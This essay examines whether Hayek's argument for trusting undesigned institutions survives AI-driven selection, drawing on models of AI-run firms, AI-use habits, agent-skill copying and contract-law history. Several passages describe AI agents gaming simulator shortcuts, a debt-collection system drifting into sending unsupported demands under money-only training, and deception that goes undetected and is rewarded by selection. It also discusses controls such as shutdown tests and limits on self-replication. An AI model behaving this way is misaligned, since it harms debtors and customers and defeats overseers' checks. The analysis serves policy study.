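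*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline assume uninterrupted progress in AI and a public that never challenges it. Davidson similarly argues that a slow decline would give people time to understand the problem, with AI to help them respond. These are fair criticisms of any forecast that treats the decline as inevitable, but they are less reassuring if the change is sudden. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms replace workers gradually under some conditions. Under others, an industry already consists of all-human and all-machine firms, and a small improvement in AI makes the machine firms cheaper and wipes out the human ones. People might then have very little warning that they were about to lose their own industry, even after years of warning about AI in general.

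### Institutions that AI already runs

There is little direct evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a routine test in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine to see whether it could manage a simple business. Claude behaved in problematic ways throughout. The test used an earlier model, so it is a poor guide to what AI can manage now. It also had little to do with selection, because nobody would have copied the business if it had succeeded, and nobody's survival depended on it.

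Researchers have since built more demanding simulations. In *Business Arena* (2026), an AI agent runs a shop that sells to businesses in other countries over a long period. Its designers had to guard against agents earning high scores by exploiting shortcuts in the simulator instead of running the business well. *MiniCorp* (2026) simulates an online retailer in which agents with different roles discuss events and make decisions with lasting effects on the market. The agents coordinated with one another and adapted when the market responded. The simulation is partly meant to produce records for training other agents, so what works in a simulated company could shape the agents that later work in real ones.

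These projects test whether AI can run a company, which is a precondition for what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They don't test whether companies that need fewer people outgrow the rest, or whether that growth leaves their customers, neighbors and former employees worse off. Finding out would require following many real firms for years after they replaced most of their staff, and comparing how they spent their profits with how similar firms spent theirs when they still needed workers.

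## Can the rules of competition be set so that selection favors people?

In the three-town example, the town that gave its residents nothing grew fastest, so other towns had a reason to copy it. Suppose a national law had required every town to pay its residents at least 20% of its output. No town could then get ahead by cutting its residents off, and AI-run towns would have to compete in other ways, such as running their machines better. The law would have changed how towns could succeed without anyone planning which one did best.

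A defender of Hayek's evolutionary argument could say that selection deserves trust only if it runs within suitable rules, and that people may have to write those rules deliberately.

### No market without rules

Vanberg pointed out in his 1986 critique of Hayek that markets do not exist apart from rules that restrict buyers and sellers, whether custom, private sanctions or the state enforces them. A market where sellers may lie about their goods favors different sellers than one where they must tell the truth, so we can't say whether markets in general favor honesty.

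Vanberg (1994), in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, extends the point to cultural evolution. Someone who knows the rules of a tennis tournament can predict what kind of player will reach the final. Without knowing the rules, they can say only that the successful will survive, which is true by definition. Vanberg concludes that Hayek's theory makes sense only as a claim about evolution under particular constraints. He judges the results by whether institutions benefit the people who live with them, a standard that recurs in Hayek's own books.

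Hayek accepted most of this for markets. In 1939, he distinguished planning a lasting system of general rules, within which people decide how to earn a living, from planning by specific orders, and objected only to the latter. In a passage that Vanberg quotes, he also says that competition and private property are useful mainly when owners gain from all the useful services of their property and bear all the damage it does to others. The lenders who used the frightening debt-collection system did not meet this condition, because their debtors bore most of the damage.

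Hayek also explains why legislation must sometimes correct law that judges have developed case by case. Judges change the law gradually, which may be too slow when circumstances are wholly new. They also can't easily reverse a bad rule, because it would be unfair to apply a new one to the past dealings of people who relied on the old one. A legislature can announce a new rule in advance and apply it only to the future. Hayek lists the law on creditors and debtors among the fields that one side had largely shaped in its own interest. He therefore expressly allowed the kind of correction a legislature would make by banning false demands for payment.

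Hayek was less consistent about cultural evolution as a whole. In *The Fatal Conceit*, he called it a contradiction in terms to take control of a process of trial and error and shape it to our present wishes. Vanberg replies that this confuses steering evolution toward a particular result with setting the rules under which it runs, a distinction Hayek had drawn for markets.

### Competition between groups that use AI differently

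People could also influence what selection favors by changing who competes with whom. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models this for creative and other skilled work. In the model, some people use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

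In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person around, whose skill is z. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail:

new skill ~ Gumbel(z − α, β)

Here z is the skill of the person being copied, α is how far learners most often fall short of it, and β is how much their results vary. AI reduces both α and β, and substitution reduces them more. A smaller α helps the individual user, but the next generation learns from the group's best result, and a smaller β makes exceptional results rarer. The average learner reaches about z − α + 0.58β, while the best of N learners can expect to reach z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

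In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both. The table applies these cuts to a group of 1,000 people, using invented unaided values of α = 5 and β = 1.

| Everyone's use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
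| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitute users do best on average, so people who copy the AI habits of more skilled acquaintances tend to become substitute users. But a group of substitute users improves by only 1.2 points per generation, less than half as much as a group of complement users. In a mixed group, everyone learns from the same top performer, so substitute users also benefit from other people's breakthroughs, which is another free-rider problem. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, a population that began with some complement users overtook one that began with some substitute users after 18 generations. But when both kinds of user were in a single population, substitution took over.

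Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People now chose their AI habits mainly by comparing themselves with members of their own group. This gave the complement group time to build a lead, which other groups then copied. In one simulation, complement use took over when 85% of comparisons were within a person's own group. A broader set of runs, with different assumptions about how AI affects learning, required more than 90%. Below that level, complement use sometimes spread for a while, but substitution later displaced it. The broader result is safer to rely on, because the values printed for the single simulation give both uses the same reduction in α, so substitution would have no individual advantage to overcome.

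Group selection can therefore protect human skill in principle, but only if the boundaries between groups are strong. Real boundaries are probably much weaker, because companies in many countries use the same few AI products and can see one another's results. Strengthening them would also slow the spread of good practices by imitation. Zhong and colleagues suggest preserving the boundaries between organizations, training specialized models and using more varied training data, but nobody knows whether this would be enough. They acknowledge that the model has little empirical support, and that AI might speed up learning so much that skills reach a very high level before progress stalls.

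### Learned conduct and fixed prohibitions

Rules can also apply directly to how AI agents behave. Brennan and colleagues compare prohibitions that designers build in with conduct that agents learn from people. In the debt-collection example, an agent might have to choose whether to send a demand that the lender's records don't support.

A designer might give the system a fixed penalty for each unsupported demand. If the system weighs that penalty against the money it could collect, it will almost always send the demand once the sum is large enough, even if people never approve of this.

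Alternatively, the system can learn from how people respond. In a simple version of Brennan and colleagues' model, it sends the demand with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is how many times the situation has come up and k is how many of those times people rewarded sending. After 100 cases in which people always rewarded holding back, the probability is 1/102, or about 1%.

Later training can erode what the system has learned. Suppose the developer trains it with an automatic scorer that counts only the money collected. Each round adds one to both k and n, so after 100 rounds the probability of a violation is 101/202, or 50%. Unlearning takes as many rounds as learning did, but the first violation is likely to come much sooner. The last column of the table assumes that an evaluator checks one decision per round.

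| Cases learned from people | Rounds of money-only training until half the copies break the rule | Rounds until the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Long experience with people therefore delays the first violation much less than it delays a complete reversal. After 100 cases, each copy still breaks the rule 1% of the time, so if 100 copies run at once and the evaluator checks them all, at least one violation is more likely than not in the next round.

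Systems that forget older results are even more fragile. If a system moves a tenth of the way toward each new result, money-only training reverses its conduct within seven rounds, however long it learned from people. Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks trained to predict which action their environment would reward. Networks that kept retraining on their whole history broke the rule about 12% of the time after about 21 rounds of task-only training per situation, while those trained only on the newest case broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds. Brennan and colleagues propose testing this on a language model. If language models behave similarly, a safety test at release is weak evidence of how a system will behave if its developer keeps training it. The AI populations in Lo and Zhao's model lose good behavior in a similar way once people's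 help stops favoring it.

Training can't erode a true prohibition, but the designer may have prohibited the wrong thing. Brennan and colleagues also consider intermediate options, in which the designer starts the system with imaginary cases of people rewarding restraint. The table shows a system over 139 encounters with the same situation. In the middle columns, the designer is right that people never approve of the action. In the last column, people reward the action 5% of the time, and whenever they do, every copy that held back is dropped.

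| Imaginary cases of restraint | Designer right: expected violations by one copy | Designer right: chance that 100 copies never break the rule | Designer wrong: chance that a system of 100 copies survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.9 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Complete prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

No option does well in both of the last two columns. Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibiting an action if the designer can be sure that people never approve of it, but recommend learning instead if people's judgments are uncertain or may change. No option is safe if the designer is unsure and a single violation would end the deployment.

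This dilemma is so severe partly because copies that wrongly hold back leave no successors. If such copies keep some of their customers, a system can do better by always holding back until there is enough evidence that people approve of the action. Its restraint then lasts for a number of training rounds proportional to how much it learned from people, and it commits no violations during that time. This resembles Hayek's view of legislation, in which a rule binds everyone until there is good reason to change it.

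The agents in the model have only two choices and can't ask anyone for guidance. They also learn whatever their environment rewards. If lenders rather than debtors judge the debt-collection system, it will learn what lenders approve of.

### Governing how AI systems reproduce and compete

Müller and colleagues defend early regulation of evolving AI by citing the Rio Declaration's principle that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments could limit how systems copy themselves, control what they pass on, or change which traits selection favors. A ban on systems that copy themselves without supervision would restrict few ordinary users, while strict control over what systems pass on could restrict everyone who adapts an existing model.

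Rana and Singh propose more specific requirements. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, model modifications and the reward models used in training. They could not release a system that can obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature and have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run, because an inspection before release would miss such changes.

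Lineage records would help in the example of the hospital system that went through 60 versions before its harm appeared, because investigators could at least find out what changed and when. But Rana and Singh call their requirements "thresholds" without saying how much memory or variation is too much. Revoking a signature also does little once people can run a downloaded model on their own computers.

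Other proposals concern the institutions in which agents work together. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. Human communities rely heavily on reputation, but an agent that loses its reputation can be replaced by a copy under another name. Törnberg therefore proposes holding identifiable people or organizations responsible for what their agents do.

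Törnberg's main example is a scientific journal for AI agents that do research. The people or organizations running the agents would earn credits when their agents reviewed other papers adequately, and spend credits to submit their own. This discourages free riding but encourages superficial reviews and deals between reviewers, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews. Reviewers should come from different model families where possible, because copies of one model tend to miss the same errors. Humans would set research goals and acceptable risks, and agents would decide how to pursue the goals.

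Törnberg runs an experimental journal of this kind, called MoltJournal, and proposes giving similar populations of agents different rules to see which rules work best. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible before a human society adopts a rule.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adapts the Price equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents. Separate terms track selection among the people, selection among the AI agents, and how the success of each is related to the performance of the other. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as ways to make individual success depend more on cooperation. The equation could help show whether a firm is improving because its people are doing better or because its AI agents are. But it measures organizations' performance, so harm to outsiders would not count unless someone added it to the measure.

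### Who knows enough to set the rules?

A follower of Hayek could object that all these proposals require knowledge that planners lack. Someone has to decide how separate groups should be, what conduct to prohibit, which AI abilities are too dangerous, and which research goals deserve support. Hayek favored competition because nobody knows in advance which solutions are best, and a regulator who knew enough to choose the right selection criterion might not need selection.

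Vanberg's distinction between general rules and prescribed outcomes answers part of this objection. A legislature can prohibit false demands for payment without knowing the best way to collect debts. It only has to know that such demands are harmful, and lenders can go on experimenting with everything else. If it ordered every lender to use a particular system, it would have to know that this system was better than all the alternatives, including those not yet invented.

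By this standard, a ban on AI systems that deploy themselves is easy to defend because it prohibits one action and leaves developers free to compete in other ways. Törnberg's research goals are closer to prescribed outcomes, and he warns that rewarding progress toward them could make research too narrow.

The distinction helps less when a prohibition is hard to enforce. Cloud companies can refuse to rent computers to an AI system that has no human customer behind it, but no company can block deception in the same way. Someone has to judge which statements are deceptive, and that judgment becomes part of the selection criterion. Systems that deceive undetected will then do better than those that are caught. Brennan and colleagues point out that an instruction not to do something is a prohibition only if the system never does it.

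Setting penalties also requires knowledge. Suppose a false demand earns a lender $50, and courts trace one in ten. False demands remain profitable unless the lender has to pay more than $500 for each one traced. The legislature doesn't need to know how to collect debts, but it does need to know roughly how often courts trace false demands. If the software learns to leave fewer traces, the penalty has to rise.

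A rule can also be general in form while largely prescribing an outcome. The law requiring every town to pay its residents 20% of its output treats all towns alike and doesn't choose a winner. But to set that figure well, lawmakers would need to know how much people need and how much the payments would slow growth. Similarly, a rule that kept groups apart to protect human skill would depend on an estimate of how strong the boundaries have to be. Prohibiting a recognized harm takes much less knowledge than guaranteeing that people will do well.

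Vanberg accepts that lawmakers can't know in advance which general rules are best, and he also recommends competition between rules. Countries could try different laws on AI, and people could compare the results. This works best if people can move to the countries whose laws suit them. But if AI-run firms pay most of the taxes and can move more easily than people, governments will compete to attract the firms. A country that required firms to support its residents could lose those firms to a country that didn't.

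Countries could prevent this by agreeing on a common minimum, but then no country would be left without one for comparison. Hayek objected to this kind of exclusive power to experiment because it prevents people from discovering better solutions. The objection is weaker for a treaty that prohibits only a few dangerous actions, such as releasing AI systems that copy themselves without supervision. Countries would lose little by giving up that experiment, and one country's mistake could harm all the others. A common rule on how much AI-run firms owe to residents is harder to defend on these grounds, because nobody knows the right amount and countries could learn a lot by trying different ones. But this is also the rule that competition between countries would be most likely to undermine.

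## Do undesigned outcomes lose their claim to trust?

When nobody knows the right rule, as with how much AI-run firms should owe to residents, a follower of Hayek would look for one that has lasted. That is good advice only if four conditions hold. Whether a rule spreads must depend on how people fare under it, including the people it harms. The rule must have been in use for longer than its harms take to appear. The groups that use it must be separate, so that a bad version can fail in one place while people elsewhere use a different one. And people must be able to leave or object, because otherwise how they fare has little effect on which rules last.

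A rule that fails one of these conditions can't make up for it by doing very well on another. If landlords judge their own disputes with tenants, a rule that has lasted 500 years is no better for tenants than one that has lasted 50.

### A rule of contract law

In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The English court held that someone who breaks a contract must pay for the losses that normally follow, but for unusual losses only if both sides could have foreseen them when they made the contract. Under this rule, the carrier did not owe the mill's owners their lost profits. Courts in much of the English-speaking world still apply some version of this rule.

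The rule meets the conditions fairly well. Businesses that dislike it can agree on a different one, so its survival partly reflects the choices of people who live with it. Its harms usually appear soon after someone breaks a contract, so 170 years is plenty of time to notice them. England, Australia and each American state can change their own versions, but judges read one another's decisions, so there have been fewer independent trials than courts. The rule has a weaker claim to the trust of people who had no real say in the contract, such as a customer who clicks through standard terms.

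Legal scholars have also proposed a way for case law to improve even if judges don't know which rules are best. A bad rule wastes money, so people have more reason to fight over it in court instead of settling. Suppose they litigate a bad rule three times as often as a good one, and judges toss a coin to decide whether to replace the rule. The law will then be good about three quarters of the time, because bad rules come up for replacement more often. But selection through litigation can also favor one side. If insurers can afford to settle every case they might lose, courts will mostly hear the cases that insurers expect to win.

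In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) examined whether the economic loss rule, which borders on contract law, settled over time. The rule generally prevents people from suing for negligence over purely financial losses, so they can recover only what their contracts provide. For example, a family whose house needs expensive repairs may be unable to sue a careless subcontractor with whom it had no contract. In 461 appeals over construction disputes between 1970 and 2005, the rule did not settle, and it developed differently in different American states.

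This is evidence against steady progress toward one best rule. It is compatible with the coin-tossing story, in which the law never settles but is good most of the time, though it doesn't show that the law was good that often. The better evidence for the 1854 rule is that businesses free to replace it have often kept it, but the family with the damaged house never had that freedom.

### Instructions that AI agents share

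An agent skill is a file of instructions, often with some code, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as testing a website. Anthropic formally introduced the idea in October 2025. By November 2026, one platform listed more than 4 million skills, according to *Skill-Composer* (2026).

Agent skills spread largely because people copy and edit one another's files. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that two thirds had at least one copy or close variant. The collection contained only about 56,000 distinct skills. In 95% of the matching pairs, the two files had different authors. Skill registries don't track this copying.

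Skills spread for reasons only loosely connected to the welfare of the people they affect. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 84,200 skills and about 750,000 revisions. Skill authors mostly tried to make their skills do more or be easier for agents to find, and focused less on reliability and risk. Even when they changed a skill for security reasons, automated scanners seldom found less risk afterward. Users benefit from a skill that does more, but if a skill causes an agent to leak a customer's records, the customer has no influence over who copies it next.

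Failures are unlikely to stay local. Zhu and colleagues started with 938 skills containing code relevant to security and traced 6,376 related skills, of which 2,676 contained the same pattern. The code isn't necessarily harmful, but any flaw in it may exist in many places under different names. A user can delete a bad skill in seconds, which is much easier than moving to another country, but someone who hears that a skill is faulty can't easily check whether their own descends from it.

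Selection has also left many inferior versions in place. In the families that Zhu and colleagues analyzed by name, 67% of skills had a better variant. The practice is also little more than a year old, which is too short a time to reveal a harm as slow as a hospital's loss of experienced doctors. If a skill is widely copied, it has probably been useful to somebody, but we can infer little else from its popularity.

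### Trust without group selection

Undesigned institutions can be defended without relying on the success of groups. Steele argues that customs evolve as the bicycle did, and he presents this account as a third way between deliberate design and group selection. He attributes the view to Hume, Ferguson and the economist Carl Menger, all of whom Hayek claimed as predecessors. On Steele's account, private property lasted because a great many people over the centuries judged that it worked.

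A group's combined judgment can be much more reliable than each member's. Suppose 101 people each compare two practices, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all follow the advice of the same AI system, the majority is right only as often as the system is, so even a system that is right 90% of the time would do worse than the independent majority.

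People can also keep a practice that most of them would not choose again. Steele compares customs to electrical sockets, which are useful partly because everyone has the same kind. Once a standard is established, switching may be too expensive even if another would have been better from the start. Trades can harm people who take no part in them, as in the fishing village from Sugden's *The Evolution of the Market*.

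Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* makes a similar case. It argues that successful undesigned systems spread feedback among many people, let users leave, and follow simple general rules. Users abandon poor products, and developers copy the ones that keep their users. This comes close to meeting the conditions for trusting what survives, but it leaves out people who are affected without being users. The debtors in the earlier example couldn't stop using the frightening debt collector, because the lenders were its customers.

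Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, defends the process more than its results. He thinks markets and science deserve special trust because they keep correcting themselves as circumstances change. He quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who doubted that spontaneous orders promote welfare at all, and answers that markets have lifted enormous numbers of people out of poverty. This is a good answer to such a broad doubt, but markets and science are two of the most successful undesigned orders, so we can't judge from them how far to trust a new one.

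Koralus and Cosmos Institute worry that AI could weaken the human judgment their argument relies on. Koralus fears that people who rely on a central AI system's picture of the world for every decision will learn less from experience. He would rather AI ask people useful questions than steer them toward answers.

The economist Lynne Kiesling describes a milder version of this problem on her website, Knowledge Problem. An AI agent buys a household's electricity, charges its car and adjusts its heating overnight. The household may save money, but people often discover what they want by seeing the results of their choices, and they may not understand why the agent chose as it did. Kiesling thinks AI moves the problem of dispersed knowledge into the relationship between people and their agents without solving it.

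Kiesling also reports a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which everyone used AI agents and the resulting congestion reduced welfare by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the gains. She thinks this vindicates Hayek, and it does support his argument that prices coordinate dispersed knowledge. But it counts somewhat against his evolutionary argument, because the agents didn't develop prices by themselves.

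Steele and his successors are probably right that group selection was never the best reason to trust markets. Their argument is weaker for the rules that interested Hayek most, those whose benefits people can't see. It also holds only if people can judge what AI does for them and don't all rely on the same adviser.

### Has AI removed the case for trust?

Some evidence supports the view that survival is no reason to trust an outcome of AI-driven selection. *Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that if most AI systems in a market pursue profit, they may develop norms that favor short-term gain or exploit loopholes in regulation. Norms can also take hold among agents very quickly, through a process that doesn't require them to be good for people. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents adopted the habits of particular communities and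 objected when others broke them. They also posted more after receiving many upvotes, and drifted away from the personalities they had declared.

But AI's involvement doesn't always break the conditions. Kiesling and her coauthors have built an experimental energy market in which thermostats, batteries and car chargers bid for electricity according to their owners' preferences. An owner will notice fairly soon if the house is cold or the bill is high, and can change the settings. Neighbors who use different software can compare results. A bidding method that lasted for years under these conditions would have earned some trust, at least from the people paying the bills.

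AI development can also be a useful undesigned order. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, describe it as decentralized experimentation with many of the strengths that Hayek's followers admire. They also warn that AI can strengthen harmful undesigned orders, such as conspiracy networks and violent militias, by making persuasive material easier to produce. So we can't tell whether a practice's survival counts in its favor just from knowing that it involves AI.

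### Keeping old rules and doubting new ones

A more conservative response is to keep trusting inherited rules but withhold trust from new AI practices until they earn it. Dickinson (2026) defends something like the first half in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general rules on contract, property and fraud already cover most of what AI can do, because a lie is still fraud even if an AI writes it. In his view, laws written for a particular technology tend to protect established companies and go out of date, while the old rules adapt case by case.

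This is persuasive about fraud, but the age of a rule matters less to the argument than it seems to. Dickinson relies mostly on the rules being general and on lawmakers being unable to predict technology, and a new rule against fraud could be just as general.

Steele's point that a rule has been proven only under past conditions further limits the conservative view. For example, the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale* gives a customer with an unusual amount at stake a reason to warn the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more. Giving a warning took some effort in 1854, but today an AI agent could attach a list of 10,000 possible losses to every order at almost no expense.

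If the carrier's own agent read the list of risks and priced each one, the rule might work better than it ever has. If nobody read the list, customers could argue that the carrier had foreseen nearly everything, and the rule would limit very little. We can't tell from the rule's long history which is more likely, because customers have never been able to give warnings so easily. The history is still useful for ordinary deals between people, where less has changed.

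The second half of the conservative view is right that agent skills have not yet earned much trust, but it may suggest that new practices need only time to earn it. If the outsiders harmed by skills have no influence over which ones spread, another century of copying will not make a skill's survival better evidence that it is good for those outsiders.

### Trusting the conditions

People may never have had good reason to trust an outcome just because nobody designed it. Storr and Martin (2008), in *On Perverse Emergent Orders*, use mobs and harmful belief systems as examples of undesigned orders that don't benefit society. A rioting crowd can behave in a recognizable pattern without anyone planning the riot.

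Designed procedures can also meet the conditions. A clinical trial is planned from start to finish, yet it connects a drug's approval to how patients fare. It tests the drug on a limited number of people while others receive something else, and lets participants withdraw. We have more reason to trust a drug that passes such a trial than a remedy that merely became popular.

On this view, the nature of the feedback matters more than whether anyone designed the outcome. The political theorist Gus diZerega (2025) distinguishes between undesigned systems partly by their feedback. He reserves "spontaneous order" for systems such as science and the market, where explicit rules produce simple, standardized signals, and puts language, culture and common law in a broader class. He also asks who can contribute to each system. A market price, for instance, depends on what people are willing and able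 to pay, so it reflects a rich customer's wishes much more strongly than a poor one's.

Checking the conditions takes some of the judgment that Hayek's argument was supposed to spare us, as his defenders could object, but usually less than judging the rule directly. We can see that tenants have no influence in a landlords' court without knowing what the best tenancy law would be. The condition about time is harder to check, because we can't be sure that a rule has outlasted its harms if we don't know what those harms are. This uncertainty is a reason for more caution about a practice that is both new and already everywhere.

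In an essay for Econlib, the philosopher Elaine Sternberg offers a different reason to prefer undesigned orders to planned ones, which is that they are better insofar as they respect liberty, since nobody imposes them. She accepts that economists dispute how far such orders are optimal, and that a good market depends on property rights, freedom of contract and the rule of law. Her argument supports leaving people free to make their own arrangements, but it does not show that the combined result will be good for them. It is also weaker for arrangements that AI agents make among themselves or that burden people who never agreed to them.

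If we trust outcomes because of the conditions that produced them, we can explain why the 1854 rule deserves more trust than a popular agent skill, and why it might lose some of that trust if AI agents start writing most contracts. The lack of a designer still has some value, because many people trying different things will often run more independent trials than a planner would. This advantage disappears when nearly everyone copies the same file.

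### If people choose, is the result still undesigned?

The argument between Hendrycks and Boudry seems to leave a follower of Hayek with two bad options. If people choose which AI systems to copy, the result is partly designed, so Hayek's respect for undesigned outcomes may not apply. If nobody chooses, AI systems evolve without human direction, which Hendrycks and Boudry both think would be dangerous.

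Markets may offer an answer to this objection, because thousands of firms choose AI systems for their own purposes but nobody chooses the overall mix. Sternberg's Econlib essay defines a spontaneous order by the absence of a coordinator and describes it as an "unintended order of intentional action". By that definition, the mix can be undesigned even if people deliberately chose every system in it, as with Steele's bicycle, which had designers at every stage.

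*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) nevertheless calls the future of such an economy "a design choice", because people can build institutions that influence which agents companies create and how the agents interact. Both descriptions can be right, since people can design a marketplace without deciding which products will succeed in it.

So markets do escape the dilemma, but this doesn't make their results trustworthy. For that, someone has to learn something when choosing, and in markets for AI this may not happen. Suppose two agent skills work equally well and each has one user. Each newcomer picks a skill at random without testing either, with probability equal to that skill's current share of users. After a very large number of newcomers, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the skills has more than 90% of the users. An observer would probably conclude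 that this skill was clearly better.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that marketplaces now accept skills based on combined signals from usefulness and moderation, where they once relied on one checker's score. The combined signals improve on a single score if users report what happened when they ran the skill, but add much less if users mainly install whatever others have installed.

A market can also acquire something close to a coordinator. If most agents choose skills from a ranking controlled by one company, that company largely determines which skills spread. It doesn't fully design the result, because it doesn't know which skills people will submit. But its mistakes will affect nearly everyone, and its interests may differ from theirs.

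### Why this doesn't favor planning

If a practice's survival is no evidence of its merit, we have one less reason to trust it, but that doesn't show it is bad. We are left to judge it as we would without a track record, and an untested plan has no track record either. Someone who wants to replace the practice still has to show that the replacement is likely to be better.

Tupy and Boettke argue, in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), that planners also lack knowledge that markets can use, and that more powerful AI would not solve this problem. Their argument supports markets over central planning even if the evolutionary one fails, but it does not show that a market will protect people who don't bid in it.

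Planned rules can also be hard to correct. According to Dickinson, American agencies face so many procedural requirements that they may avoid updating their rules. Koralus gives the example of employers enrolling workers by default in a pension plan that buys index funds. The default may suit most workers today, but it gives them less practice making financial decisions, which could matter if the economy changes. A planner who asks only whether people are better off now would miss this effect.

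Suppose a government responded to malicious agent skills by creating a single official library and banning all other skills. Expert reviewers would probably remove many dangerous files. But if they approved a skill with a hidden flaw, every agent that needed such a skill might use it, and nobody would have an alternative to compare it with. The reviewers might also hear much more from software companies than from people whose records an agent had leaked.

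Wood and colleagues prefer voluntary standards and private governance, with a federal structure that allows local differences. This would allow more independent trials than an official library and let users switch certifiers. But companies have little reason to adopt a voluntary standard that mainly protects outsiders. If several independent certifiers reviewed skills and had to compensate anyone harmed by a flaw they negligently missed, they would have a reason to protect people who never chose the skill. After some years, a certifier's survival would be better evidence that its approval could be trusted.
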